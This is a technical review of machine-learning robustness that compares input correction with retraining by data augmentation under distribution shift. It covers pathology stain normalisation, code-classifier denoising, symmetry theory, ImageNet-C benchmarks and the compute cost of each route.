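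None of these results come from a frozen classifier. In the normalised arms, Tellez and colleagues trained and tested the network on normalised images, so their results apply to a developer who has not yet trained the classifier. A hospital with a frozen classifier could normalise only the new slides, which would then differ slightly from the images the classifier learned from. A similar mismatch lowered accuracy on denoised images in the diffusion experiments. The mismatch may be small for the neural normaliser, which is designed to reproduce the training hospital's colours, but Tellez and colleagues did not measure it.

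### What newer pathology studies add

Newer results mostly agree that stain normalisation is unreliable, but they don't all favour augmentation.

*Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* supports the 2019 ranking. On a test that simulates several hospitals, it compares three classical normalisers with stain augmentation, which randomly changes the stain during training. Balanced accuracy, the mean of the per-class accuracies, was 79.8% with ordinary stain augmentation and 79.9% with a stronger version. It was 78.1% with the Reinhard normaliser, 77.1% with Macenko and 73.1% with Vahadane. Only the Vahadane gap is clearly larger than chance would produce, because results for a single method typically varied by 3 to 6 points and each method had 15 results. The paper's description of the ranking of the methods as "unambiguous" is therefore too strong. Each normaliser replaced the augmentation,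 so the comparison does not include using both or using neither.

One reason normalisation can do harm, according to the same paper, is that colour carries some of the evidence for the label, and making all slides the same colour can erase part of it. A simple classifier given only colour statistics, with no information about the shapes of cells, reached an AUC of 0.725.

*Pyramid-level training with stain normalization for breast cancer lymph-node metastasis segmentation* reports the opposite order. Its networks outline the tumour in a slide instead of classifying the slide, and the score is the Dice coefficient, which measures how well the predicted and true outlines overlap. The score was 88.46% without stain treatment. Augmentation lowered it to 87.94%, Macenko normalisation raised it to 89.12%, and Vahadane normalisation, which did worst on oral cancer, raised it to 90.28%. These scores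 come from the validation set, which developers normally use to choose settings. If its slides resembled the training slides, there was little shift for augmentation to guard against, which would explain why it didn't help. Neither this comparison nor the one on oral cancer includes a neural normaliser like the one in the 2019 table.

Stain normalisation doesn't reliably help larger networks either. *Beyond Diagnostic Performance* (2025) applied it to three pathology foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on slides for use in many tasks. Normalisation improved accuracy in only some of the tests on shifted data. On one test set, it changed the accuracy of UNI by 13 points and that of Prov-GigaPath by 12 points, in opposite directions. A hospital therefore can't assume that a normaliser that helps one model will help another, even on the same slides.

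Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the clearest negative result in *Impact of stain variation and color normalization for prognostic predictions in pathology*. They trained a network on one batch of slides to predict how patients' disease would develop, then tested it on a second batch prepared from the same tissue blocks at another time. The batches therefore differed mainly in how the slides were prepared. The network failed on the second batch, even after stain normalisation. Either the normalisation left some colour differences, or preparation changes something other than colour that the network had relied on.

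### Correcting program code instead of fine-tuning

Comparisons on classifiers of program code have a different weakness, which is the choice of competing method. Tian, Chen and Zhang (2023), in *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising*, correct variable names, which don't affect what a program does but can mislead a classifier. In their example, a classifier labels a bubble sort program "selection sort" when one of its variables has "selection" in its name. After the corrector renames that variable "count", the classifier labels the program correctly.

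CodeDenoise, the corrector by Tian and colleagues, first makes several copies of the program, each with a randomly renamed variable. It treats the prediction as suspect unless most copies get the same label as the original. If the prediction is suspect, CodeDenoise takes the variable to which the classifier gives the most attention and uses a pretrained language model to generate a replacement that suits the context. Tian and colleagues fine-tuned this model on the training programs that the classifier labels correctly. CodeDenoise tries the variables one by one until the label changes.

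Tian and colleagues split each test set in half, fine-tuned the classifier on one half, and compared the fine-tuned version with CodeDenoise on the other. They tested three pretrained models on six datasets, with tasks such as recognising a program's author or predicting defects.

| Average accuracy (%) | Original | Fine-tuned | With CodeDenoise |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 91.06 | 91.54 | 93.39 |
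| GraphCodeBERT | 90.91 | 91.23 | 92.42 |
| CodeT5 | 91.26 | 91.52 | 93.26 |

CodeDenoise corrected 22.4% of the wrong predictions and made 0.07% of the right ones wrong, compared with 9.6% and 0.4% for fine-tuning. The averages overstate the benefit somewhat because they count the authorship task as much as the others, although it had only 66 programs in the evaluation half. Four more correct answers on that task raised CodeT5's accuracy by 6 points. Without it, the average gain is 1.4 points for CodeDenoise and 0.2 for fine-tuning.

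Fine-tuning had little chance of doing better because the extra half of the test set added little new information. It came from the same source as the training data and was only an eighth to a sixth as large. The experiment also didn't compare the corrector, which renames variables, with a classifier trained on copies with renamed variables, which would learn to ignore the names. Without that comparison, the result doesn't show that correction beats data augmentation. The test data weren't shifted either. The experiment does show that a corrector can raise accuracy on ordinary data when the classifier relies on something irrelevant to the label.

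The check for suspect predictions was essential. Without it, CodeDenoise spoiled 13.3% of the correct predictions on the defect task, where the three models were right about 84% of the time, a loss of about 11 points of accuracy. In a separate test, Tian and colleagues applied CodeDenoise only to the programs that the models had got wrong, and it corrected 40.7% of them, a gain of about 6.5 points. Applying CodeDenoise to every program would therefore lower accuracy by more than 4 points. With the check, it fixed about one error in five on this task and spoiled only 0.3% of the correct predictions.

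The renamed copies were useful only for finding errors. When Tian and colleagues used the most common label among the copies as the answer, a form of prediction correction, they fixed only 1.5% of the errors on the defect task. They expect CodeDenoise and fine-tuning to work well together, since CodeDenoise can process inputs before a fine-tuned model classifies them, but they left testing the combination for later work.

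## Whether the two routes generalise alike

On Gaussian noise, input correction with SuperStAR raised the average accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 to 43.4%, and data augmentation with AugMix raised it to 41.9%. These similar averages don't show that the two methods generalise alike, because they may get different images right and may respond differently to a shift that neither was built for.

### Equal averages can hide different mistakes

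The two remedies have accuracies of 43.4% and 41.9%, but they could be right on almost the same images or on entirely different ones. The overlap is probably large, because the untreated network already gets 31.1% of the images right and most of those are likely to stay right with either remedy. Lin and colleagues published only averages, so their results don't show how large the overlap is.

An owner can measure how often the two remedies are right on the same inputs by running both on one labelled sample. Suppose that, out of 400 inputs, both are right on 220, only the corrector is right on 60, only the retrained classifier is right on another 60, and both are wrong on the rest. Each has an accuracy of 70%, but a system that always chose the right one would reach 85%, so combining their predictions would be worth trying. If both were right on 275 inputs and each were right alone on only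 5, the same system would reach only about 71%.

### Exact and partial inversion

Input correction has one guarantee that augmentation lacks. Suppose a shift $T$ turns each source input $z$ into $T(z)$ without changing its label, and a correction $c$ undoes it exactly, so that $c(T(z)) = z$. The frozen classifier $C$ then receives the original input, and

$$C(c(T(z))) = C(z).$$

When input correction fully reverses the shift, any classifier $C$ correctly classifies exactly the inputs it would have before the shift, so it recovers its full source accuracy. For example, if a camera fault swaps the red and blue channels, swapping them again restores the photograph. A retrained classifier may reach the same average accuracy, but it has different weights and can make different mistakes.

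Most corrections are only partial. The bound that Lin and colleagues give for this case follows from a short argument. Let $E$ be the set of images that the classifier gets wrong, $D$ the source distribution and $D_c$ the distribution of the corrected images. The classifier's error on each distribution is the probability of landing in $E$, so the extra error that remains after correction is

$$D_c(E) - D(E) \;\le\; \sup_A |D_c(A) - D(A)| \;=\; d_{TV}(D, D_c).$$

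The inequality holds because $E$ is one of the sets $A$ in the definition of the total variation distance. The theorem is correct, but the printed proof takes a different approach and contains a mistake. It replaces the classifier's error on each image with the maximum possible error before integrating. Because both probability densities integrate to 1, that step would imply that no correction ever leaves any extra error.

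However, the theorem doesn't directly cover SuperStAR, which reduces an estimated Wasserstein distance rather than the total variation distance. The first can be tiny when the second is at its maximum of 1. Suppose one corner pixel has a value of exactly 0 in every source image and 0.001 in every corrected image, and nothing else differs. The Wasserstein distance is tiny, but the total variation distance is 1 because the pixel is always exactly 0 in the source images and never exactly 0 in the corrected ones. The bound then allows any amount of extra error, although the change would barely affect most classifiers. A small Wasserstein distance is therefore encouraging, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that the extra error will be small.

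### A two-class example

The accuracy of both routes can be calculated exactly in a constructed example. Each input is a single number $x$, drawn from a normal distribution with variance 1 and a mean of −1 for the negative class or +1 for the positive class. The classes are equally common. The best classifier for these source data labels an input positive when $x > 0$. Its accuracy is $\Phi(1)$, or 84.1%, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

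Now a fault adds 2 to every input, which moves the class means to 1 and 3. The frozen threshold still catches nearly all the positives but labels most of the negatives positive too:

$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(-1) + \Phi(3)\big] = \tfrac12(0.159 + 0.999) = 57.9\%.$$

Subtracting 2 from each input undoes the fault and restores 84.1%. For augmentation, suppose a developer trains a single threshold on equal numbers of shifted and unshifted examples. The best position is 1, halfway between the old threshold and the one that would suit the shifted inputs. On shifted inputs, its accuracy is

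$$\tfrac12\big[\Phi(0) + \Phi(2)\big] = \tfrac12(0.500 + 0.977) = 73.9\%,$$

and by symmetry it is the same on unshifted inputs.

| Accuracy (%) | Shifted inputs | Unshifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen threshold at 0 | 57.9 | 84.1 |
| Frozen threshold, with 2 subtracted from every input | 84.1 | 57.9 |
| Threshold trained on both kinds, at 1 | 73.9 | 73.9 |
| Threshold trained on shifted inputs only, at 2 | 84.1 | 57.9 |

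The second and fourth rows are the same classifier in two forms, because $x - 2$ is above 0 exactly when $x$ is above 2. Correction and retraining can therefore agree on every input if both account for only one known shift. Both also drop to 57.9% when the fault is absent.

On shifted inputs, the augmented classifier, with its threshold at 1, is 10 points less accurate than exact correction, but it gets some inputs right that exact correction gets wrong. Only exact correction is right on 17.1% of these inputs, and only the augmented classifier is right on 6.8%.

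The example also shows how loose the error bound can be. If a corrector subtracts 1.5 instead of 2, accuracy is 81.2%, which is 2.9 points lower than on source data. The total variation distance is 0.121, so the bound allows a drop of up to 12.1 points.

### What each route has to know

Correction does better in this example because it has more information. The corrector uses both the presence and the size of the fault, whereas the augmented threshold uses only $x$. An input of 1 could be a typical unshifted positive or a typical shifted negative, and $x$ alone is not enough to distinguish them. No classifier that uses only $x$, however complex, can exceed 73.9% accuracy on an equal mixture of shifted and unshifted inputs.

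The corrector would lose its advantage if it also had to detect the fault from $x$ alone. The best rule is then to assume a fault whenever $x$ is above 1, which is correct 73.9% of the time. Subtracting 2 from just those inputs gives an overall classification accuracy of only 68.1%, because the rule tends to be wrong on the inputs that are hardest to classify. But if a batch of 100 inputs comes from the same faulty device, its mean is close to 2 instead of 0, with a standard error of 0.14, so the corrector can detect the fault almost without error.

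However, estimating the shift from a batch can fail when class frequencies change. Suppose no fault occurs, but 80% of the new inputs are positive. The batch mean is then about 0.6. A corrector that moves the mean back to 0 subtracts 0.6 from inputs that needed no correction, and accuracy drops from 84.1% to 71.3%. Any method that matches a batch to source data runs some risk of this error, because a change in what the images show can look like a change in how the camera recorded them.

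An augmented classifier doesn't have to identify the shift in each input, but its developer must anticipate the shifts before deployment and have labelled examples to alter. In the example, a threshold chosen to handle both shifted and unshifted inputs scores 10 points lower on the unshifted ones. The loss is usually smaller for real images because they contain signs of the shift, so a network can learn to rely on different features when a photograph looks foggy. If each input in the example came with a second number giving the size of the shift, a retrained classifier could learn to subtract the shift from the input and would also reach 84.1% on both kinds of input.

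When a shift destroys information, as blur does, no correction can recover the original input exactly. Retraining may then work better, because the network can learn to use the information that remains.

### Theory for rotations and other symmetries

Mathematicians have compared the two routes mainly for symmetries, which are easier to analyse than noise or blur. For example, rotations of an image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. Any two of them combine to give one of the four, and each can be undone by one of the four. The four rotated versions of an image form its orbit. Canonicalisation picks one version from each orbit and gives only that one to the classifier. Group averaging classifies all the versions and averages the predictions.

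*When and How to Canonize* (Sverdlov, Hordan et al., 2026) compares these methods using covering numbers. The covering number $\mathcal N(A, \varepsilon)$ of a set $A$ is the smallest number of balls of radius $\varepsilon$ that cover it. On a line, a ball of radius 0.25 is an interval of length 0.5, so covering the numbers from −1 to 1 takes four. If the sign doesn't affect the label, a canonicaliser can replace $x$ by $|x|$. The classifier then receives only numbers from 0 to 1, which two balls cover. With fewer regions to learn, the same number of training examples covers each one better.

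Their theorem limits the difference between a model's average loss on new data, $L_{\text{new}}$, and its average loss on $n$ training examples, $L_{\text{train}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$|L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{train}}| \;\le\; 2c_\ell(c_h + c_f)\,\varepsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{2\mathcal N \ln 2 + 2\ln(1/\delta)}{n}}.$$

Here $M$ is the largest possible loss, and the three constants $c$ limit how fast the loss, the model and the true labelling function can change as their inputs change. Only $\mathcal N$ depends directly on the method. For a model with no protection, it is the covering number of the whole input space $K$. For a canonicalised model, it is that of the canonical inputs $c(K)$, and for a group-averaged model, that of the set of orbits $K/G$, which treats all versions of an input as one point. These satisfy

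$$\mathcal N(K/G, \varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathcal N(c(K), \varepsilon) \;\le\; \mathcal N(K, \varepsilon).$$

The bound for canonicalisation therefore lies between the other two and can equal either. For a finite group, the largest of the three numbers is at most the smallest multiplied by the number of members in the group. The group of quarter turns has four members, so the square-root term can shrink by at most half.

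Where a canonicaliser falls in this range depends on whether it is continuous. Suppose it replaces $x$ by $|x|$ when $|x|$ is above 0.5 and by $-|x|$ otherwise. It still gives $x$ and $-x$ the same canonical version, but it sends 0.51 to 0.51 and 0.49 to −0.49. This moves two nearly identical inputs far apart, and the classifier has to learn about them separately. If all the data lie close to 0.5 and −0.5, this canonicaliser does not reduce the covering number. A canonicaliser that preserves the distances between orbits, such as $|x|$, achieves the full reduction. For many symmetries, though, no continuous canonicaliser exists.

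One such symmetry is the order of the points in a point cloud. A scanner's list of points describes the same chair in any order, so a canonicaliser has to sort them. Sorting by the first coordinate is discontinuous, because two points at 0.500 and 0.501 can swap places when one moves by 0.002, even if their other coordinates are far apart. Sorting along a Hilbert curve, a winding path that fills the space, instead keeps neighbours in the list close in space. Sverdlov and colleagues prove that the covering number grows exponentially with the number of points for the first-coordinate sort, but only polynomially for the Hilbert sort. They then tested both sorts on ModelNet40, a dataset of 3D objects in 40 classes.

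| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Training accuracy minus test accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No canonicalisation | 44.1 | 55.9 |
| Simple sort | 69.2 | 25.6 |
| Hilbert sort | 74.2 | 8.2 |
| DeepSets, a network that ignores point order by design | 75.5 | 3.9 |

The order agrees with the theory. Going from the simple sort to the Hilbert sort narrows the gap between training and test accuracy by 17 points, but 12 of those points come from lower training accuracy and only 5 from higher test accuracy.

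In another experiment, Sverdlov and colleagues compared canonicalisation with augmentation. They aligned each object with its main axes, but this does not determine which way each axis points, so every object has eight possible versions. Ignoring this ambiguity gave 72.9% accuracy. Augmentation with a random version in each round of training and a canonicaliser that chose the directions by a fixed rule both gave 74.2%, although augmentation took noticeably longer to train. Averaging over all eight versions gave 76.0%. The researchers did not compare the answers from augmentation and the canonicaliser on individual objects.

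### Other theoretical results, and what they leave out

By contrast, according to Sverdlov and colleagues, Tahmasebi and Jegelka concluded in 2025 that canonicalised models can have a lower expected error than group-averaged ones if there are enough training examples. The two results are compatible because they concern different parts of the error. Sverdlov and colleagues bound the gap between training and test performance. Tahmasebi and Jegelka's result depends on approximation error, which is how far even the best model of a given kind falls short of the true function. This error is smaller for canonicalised models in some settings, and with enough data it can matter more than the gap.

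For augmentation, the main comparison is with averaging. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2020), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, show that augmented training minimises the average loss over all versions $gX_i$ of each training example,

$$\bar R_n(\theta) = \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \int_G L(\theta, gX_i)\,dQ(g),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $Q$ is the distribution from which the training program draws the transformations. Augmentation thus averages losses during training, while group averaging averages predictions during use. The two are easy to confuse, but a classifier trained with augmentation can still give different answers for two versions of the same input. A group-averaged classifier never does, provided that it averages over the whole group.

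Lyle, van der Wilk and colleagues (2020), in *On the Benefits of Invariance in Neural Networks*, showed this difference with networks trained on handwritten digits in all four quarter-turn rotations. As training went on, the networks' predictions varied less between rotations of a new digit, but more between rotations of a picture of clothing. The networks had learned to ignore rotation in digits, but not in general. Averaging over the four rotations, or using an exact canonicaliser, would give the same prediction for all four rotations of any picture, although that prediction could be wrong.

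Lyle and colleagues also put the methods in order using PAC-Bayes bounds, which limit the error of a network drawn at random from a distribution $Q$ that training produces. (This $Q$ is unrelated to the one above.) With high probability,

$$R(Q) \le \frac{1 - \exp\!\big(-\beta \hat R(Q) - \tfrac1n[\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) + \ln\tfrac1\delta]\big)}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

where $\hat R$ is the training error, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and the KL term measures how far training has moved the distribution from its starting point $P$. Averaging makes many different networks equivalent, which can only reduce the KL term. Augmentation leaves that term unchanged. The resulting order is

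$$B_{\text{averaging}} \le B_{\text{augmentation}} = B_{\text{no augmentation}}.$$

Augmentation still has benefits despite the equals sign. Lyle and colleagues prove that it makes the estimates of error and the training steps less variable, and they describe a tighter bound for it that is too hard to compute. They also warn that a lower upper bound doesn't guarantee a lower error. In their experiment on point clouds, a network that ignored the order of the points completely had an error of 24.5% and a bound of 53%, while one that ignored it only partly had almost the same error, 24.8%, but a bound of 67%. The bound for an ordinary network was 175%, which doesn't restrict the error.

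Covering-number bounds can be even less informative. If $K$ contains every 28-by-28 greyscale image with pixel values from 0 to 1, covering it takes about $10^{236}$ balls that each allow every pixel to differ by up to 0.25 from the centre, so no training set is large enough to make the square-root term small. Real images fill a much smaller region, but nobody knows its covering number.

The more serious problem for a frozen classifier is that these theorems concern models trained on canonical inputs. Such a model could do well even if its canonicaliser turned every photograph upside down, because it would have learned from upside-down photographs. A frozen classifier behind the same canonicaliser would fail. A method such as FoCAL therefore also needs canonical inputs that resemble the source data, which the theorems don't require.

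Many of the results on augmentation and averaging also assume that all versions of an input are equally common from the start, so there is no shift to recover from. Chen and colleagues relax this assumption and find that averaging over transformations reduces variance but adds bias if the transformed data differ from the originals. In *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026) find a similar trade-off in the strength of augmentation. Larger transformations make the trained model depend less on individual examples but move the training data further from the real data. None of these results cover random noise, which has no inverse, whereas a group needs an inverse for every transformation. Chen and colleagues therefore place noise augmentation outside their theory. For most of the corruptions in ImageNet-C, only experiments can show how the two routes compare.

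### Augmentation on unfamiliar corruptions

ImageNet-C's rules prohibit training on its test corruptions, but an augmentation can resemble a test corruption without being the same operation. For example, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) note in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that AugMix overlays shifted copies of a photograph, which can look like motion blur. In their tests on small images, networks trained with overlaid geometric changes did much better on motion blur than an ordinary network, while networks trained with colour changes did no better.

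To measure this resemblance, they describe each image operation $t$ by its average effect $f(t)$ on the features that a trained network extracts. The distance between an augmentation method and a corruption is then the distance from the corruption's average effect to the nearest of many sampled augmentations:

$$d = \min_{a} \big\lVert f(a) - \mathbb E_c[f(c)] \big\rVert.$$

They take the minimum because a few similar training examples are enough for a network to do well on a corruption. When they trained a network on a mixture of motion blur and impulse noise, it still did well on impulse noise until the share of noisy training images was almost zero. They then trained networks with 512 combinations of nine simple operations. A smaller distance went with a lower error (a rank correlation above 0.6) for 12 of the 15 corruption types, but not for brightness.

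If resemblance explains the gains, they should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built a second benchmark, ImageNet-C-bar, to test this. They made 30 new corruptions and kept the 10 that differed most from those in ImageNet-C. They chose severities that would make the two benchmarks about equally hard for an ordinary network. The accuracies below are for ResNet-50, averaged over five severity levels and calculated from the published error rates.

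| Training method | ImageNet-C accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C-bar accuracy (%) | Gain on ImageNet-C (points) | Gain on ImageNet-C-bar (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 41.9 | 42.3 | – | – |
| AutoAugment | 45.0 | 44.3 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Stylised images | 47.6 | 44.2 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| Noise in random patches | 50.7 | 43.4 | 8.8 | 1.1 |
| AugMix | 50.8 | 47.6 | 8.9 | 5.3 |
| DeepAugment | 53.4 | 49.0 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
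| DeepAugment with AugMix | 59.0 | 51.7 | 17.1 | 9.4 |

AugMix and patches of noise perform almost equally well on ImageNet-C, but on the new corruptions AugMix keeps 60% of its gain and noise patches keep about an eighth. Broad augmentation generally carried over better than narrow augmentation. The two DeepAugment networks came from earlier work with different training settings, so their gains are less certain. Mintun and colleagues also tested five networks whose robustness comes mainly from sources other than augmentation, such as a better architecture or more training data. These showed no consistent drop, which suggests that the new corruptions are not simply harder.

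Even the averages on ImageNet-C-bar depend heavily on a few corruptions. AugMix reduced the error on one kind of scattered noise from 68.6% to 43.2%, but on "inverse sparkles" only from 76.7% to 76.4%. Its average gain over ordinary training falls from 5.3 points to 3.1 (57.4% error to 54.3%) if that noise type and a checkerboard pattern are left out. A developer who doesn't know what the deployment site will do to its images shouldn't expect the average gain from any one benchmark.

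### Correction on unfamiliar corruptions

The diffusion model used for correction learns only what source images look like, without being given a list of corruptions, so this route might seem safer. Gao and colleagues tested DDA on both ImageNet-C and ImageNet-C-bar with the same settings.

| Accuracy at level 5 (%) | ResNet-50 | Swin-T | ConvNeXt-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C-bar, uncorrected | 25.8 | 44.2 | 47.2 |
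| ImageNet-C-bar, DDA | 29.4 | 43.8 | 46.3 |
| Change on ImageNet-C-bar (points) | +3.6 | −0.4 | −0.9 |
| Change on ImageNet-C (points) | +11.0 | +6.9 | +4.9 |

On ImageNet-C-bar, ResNet-50 kept about a third of the gain that DDA gave it on ImageNet-C, and the two newer networks became slightly less accurate with DDA. Without correction, all three networks were more accurate on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C, so the new corruptions, which Gao and colleagues describe as more difficult, were harder for DDA but not for the classifiers. One likely reason for the smaller gain is that ImageNet-C-bar contains fewer fine-grained corruptions, which DDA removes best.

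These figures can't be compared directly with those for AugMix, because Gao and colleagues tested only the highest severity, while Mintun and colleagues averaged over all five severities. Both sets of figures still show that the two routes lose much of their benefit on unfamiliar corruptions. DDA's small losses also show that a method can avoid assumptions about the corruption and still not generalise to every type.

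SuperStAR's tests on new shifts come closer to a direct comparison, since they include the same networks with and without augmentation. Lin and colleagues combined each of four noise types with a change in brightness, saturation or contrast, and did not retrain the system that selects the filters. The table averages their results over the four noise types. (Two rows of the published table have the label "speckle noise and contrast", and the second of them is evidently speckle noise and saturation.)

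| Accuracy of ResNet-50 (%) | Neither | SuperStAR only | AugMix only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise and brightness | 23.8 | 30.8 | 29.9 | 37.4 |
| Noise and saturation | 19.8 | 27.1 | 28.8 | 34.4 |
| Noise and contrast | 21.5 | 21.5 | 29.1 | 29.0 |

With brightness or saturation, the two routes again perform similarly, and their gains are nearly additive. With contrast, AugMix raises accuracy by 7.6 points, while SuperStAR leaves it unchanged. Retraining therefore degrades fairly evenly across the three combinations, whereas the corrector helps in two and has no effect in the third. The test also favours SuperStAR, because Lin and colleagues built the pairs only from corruptions on which it had already raised accuracy.

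SuperStAR sometimes lowered accuracy when it was moved to a new set of images, CIFAR-100-C. On the seven types of corruption in Lin and colleagues' main results, it never lowered the accuracy of the network with ordinary training, and it raised that accuracy by 5.9 points on glass blur, although it had changed nothing on blurred ImageNet photographs. But when they put it in front of networks trained with AugMix, NoisyMix or PuzzleMix, accuracy fell in 7 of 21 cases. Most of these losses were about a point or less, and the largest was 3.6 points. All three augmented networks lost accuracy on impulse noise and on spatter, where correction had helped the ordinary network. Whether a correction generalises therefore depends on the classifier as well as the shift, so an owner who retrains a classifier has to test the corrector again.

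## What each route costs

Retraining takes a lot of computation once, before the new classifier goes into service. An input corrector adds a smaller amount for every input, so which route takes less computation overall depends mainly on how many inputs the system will process.

### What to include

GPU time is the easiest cost to measure, but people's time can cost more. Both routes need a sample of labeled images, and if a pathologist needs two minutes to label each one, a sample of 400 takes more than 13 hours.

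| Cost | Retraining with augmentation | Correcting inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The original training images, and examples of the shift if there are any | Source images to train or tune the corrector, unless a ready-made one fits |
| Labels | The existing training labels and a labelled deployment sample | A labelled deployment sample, and sometimes labels for tuning |
| Compute | Every training run, including rejected ones | Training the corrector, then extra work on each input |
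| Delay | Weeks or months before release, none per input | Some on every corrected input |
| Storage | A second set of weights | The corrector's weights, and both versions of each image if staff need to compare them |
| Monitoring | Accuracy on fresh labelled samples | The same, and how often the corrector changes a label |
| Validation | After each retraining | After each change to the corrector or the classifier |

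The compute each route needs before deployment is easy to undercount. A developer who compares five strengths of augmentation needs five training runs. A corrector may need training too. Decorruptor, the fast diffusion corrector from *Efficient Diffusion-Driven Corruption Editor for Test-Time Adaptation*, took about two days to train on eight A40 GPUs, and its faster version took another 24 GPU-hours, for a total of about 408 GPU-hours. Training started from Stable Diffusion, so this total excludes the much larger amount of compute needed to train an image generator from scratch. DDA could use an existing diffusion model for ImageNet photographs, but a hospital that wanted to use DDA on tissue slides would probably have to train one on its own images.

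### Running times

Gao and colleagues timed DDA with ResNet-50 on an RTX 2080 Ti, a consumer GPU. Processing one image at a time, DDA took 13.5 seconds per image. A faster sampling method called DEIS cut this to 2.4 seconds but lost about a quarter of DDA's accuracy gain. MEMO, which adjusts the classifier's weights instead of the image, took 0.7 seconds. The table also lists two faster correctors, which other researchers timed on other GPUs.

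| Method | GPU | Seconds per image | GPU-hours per million images | ResNet-50 accuracy at level 5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMO | RTX 2080 Ti | 0.7 | 194 | 24.7 |
| DDA | RTX 2080 Ti | 13.5 | 3,750 | 29.7 |
| DDA with DEIS | RTX 2080 Ti | 2.4 | 667 | 27.0 |
| DiffAug, correction only | A40 | 0.5 | 139 | 27.1 |
| Decorruptor, 20 steps | L40 | 0.42 | 117 | 30.5 |
| Decorruptor, 4 steps, average of four edits | L40 | 0.14 | 39 | 32.8 |
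| Decorruptor, 4 steps, average of eight edits | L40 | 0.25 | 69 | 34.2 |

Dividing the GPU time by the accuracy gain gives the time needed for each additional correct answer. The untreated network scores 18.7%, so DDA gains 11 points and uses about 123 seconds of GPU time per additional correct answer. The figure is 29 seconds with DEIS and about one second with Decorruptor's four edits. These figures apply only to severely corrupted images. On clean images, DDA takes the same time and slightly lowers accuracy.

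Much of Decorruptor's accuracy comes from averaging over several edits. A single four-step edit takes 0.10 seconds and gives 27.5% accuracy, while four such edits take 0.14 seconds and give 32.8%. Four one-step edits take 0.08 seconds and give 32.6%. Decorruptor's corrector also needs less memory, about 5 GB compared with 10.3 GB for DDA's diffusion model. The classifier uses about 2.3 GB more in either case.

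Times from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same method. DDA took 19.5 seconds per image on an L40 in the Decorruptor paper, although the L40 is a much newer GPU than the RTX 2080 Ti. Sastry and colleagues measured 4.75 seconds on an A40, and *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) lists a total for 50,000 images on a V100 that works out at 2.9 seconds each. The times differ partly because Sastry and colleagues processed as many images at once as the GPU's memory allowed, which lowers the average time per image but not the wait for any one of them. The ratios between methods also vary. DDA took 19 times as long as MEMO in the test by Gao and colleagues, 48 times as long in the Decorruptor paper and less than 3 times as long in *Adapt in the Wild*. An owner should time a corrector on the GPU and at the batch size that the service will use.

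DDA starts from scratch on every input, so its time per input never falls as more data arrive, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. Methods that keep their weight updates are much faster. On the V100, Tent processed the 50,000 images in 110 seconds, while DDA took 146,220. MEMO, which resets the weights after each input, is also slow. In *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026), MEMO took 508 seconds to process 10,000 small photographs, compared with 3.4 seconds for the plain classifier and 25 to 41 seconds for four methods that keep their updates.

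Some corrections need no image generator. A fixed brightness change takes almost no compute, and SuperStAR can reuse one sequence of filters for a whole batch. FoCAL needs more compute because it may score dozens of candidates per image. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* describes another method that needs little compute, TF-Cal, which adjusts the frequency content of an input to match a stored prototype of the source data instead of regenerating the input.

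Processing time also depends on the size of the input. Tellez and colleagues timed stain normalisation on a whole slide of 50,000 by 50,000 pixels. The lookup-table method took 21.8 minutes, their neural network 26.0, mathematical separation of the dyes 111.2, and style transfer 217.8. Their classifiers work on patches of 128 by 128 pixels, about 150,000 to a slide, so the neural network needs only about 10 milliseconds per patch. A laboratory with 100 slides a day would still need 43 GPU-hours daily to normalise them with the network. On average, normalisation did not improve accuracy when the classifier had already been trained with colour augmentation.

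### The break-even number of inputs

Let $R$ be the compute cost of retraining and $c$ the time that correction adds to each input. After $n$ inputs, correction has cost $nc$, so the two costs are equal at

$$n^* = \frac{R}{c}.$$

If retraining takes 500 GPU-hours (1.8 million seconds) on the same GPU that would run the corrector, correction would use as much GPU time as retraining after about 133,000 images at 13.5 seconds per image, or 750,000 images at 2.4 seconds. A clinic that processes 500 images a day would take about nine months to reach 133,000, while a photo service with a million uploads a day would take just over three hours.

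The 500 hours are hypothetical, and papers often report training in epochs instead of GPU-hours. Sastry and colleagues, for instance, trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs but give no total GPU time. The Tent measurement allows a rough estimate. Tent took 2.2 milliseconds per image on the V100 to classify the image and compute a weight update from it, which is nearly the work of a training step. At that rate, 90 epochs over ImageNet's roughly 1.28 million training images would take about 70 GPU-hours. AugMix's disagreement penalty requires three versions of each image to pass through the network, which raises the estimate to about 210 GPU-hours. Loading and altering the images would add to this, as would computing gradients for the weights that Tent doesn't update.

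On the same V100, DDA could correct about 260,000 images in 210 hours. If ten epochs of fine-tuning were enough, AugMix would take about 23 hours, and the break-even point would fall to about 29,000 images. Retraining therefore seems to take less compute than DDA unless the service is small or short-lived.

### What moves the break-even point

The simple formula assumes one retraining, a ready-made corrector and correction of every input. Let $m$ be the number of retrainings that the corrector would replace, $K$ the cost of training the corrector, $f$ the share of inputs that a check sends for correction, and $c_{\text{check}}$ the time that the check takes. The break-even number becomes

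$$n^* = \frac{mR - K}{c_{\text{check}} + f c}.$$

If $K$ is larger than $mR$, correction is never cheaper. The table applies the formula to retraining runs of 500 GPU-hours each.

| Case | Break-even number of inputs |
|---|---|
| DDA on every image | 133,000 |
| DDA, replacing four retrainings | 533,000 |
| DDA on the 10% of images that a 0.05-second check flags | 1.3 million |
| Decorruptor with four edits, ignoring its training | 12.9 million |
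| Decorruptor with four edits, including its training | 2.4 million |
| A fixed filter that takes 1 millisecond | 1.8 billion |

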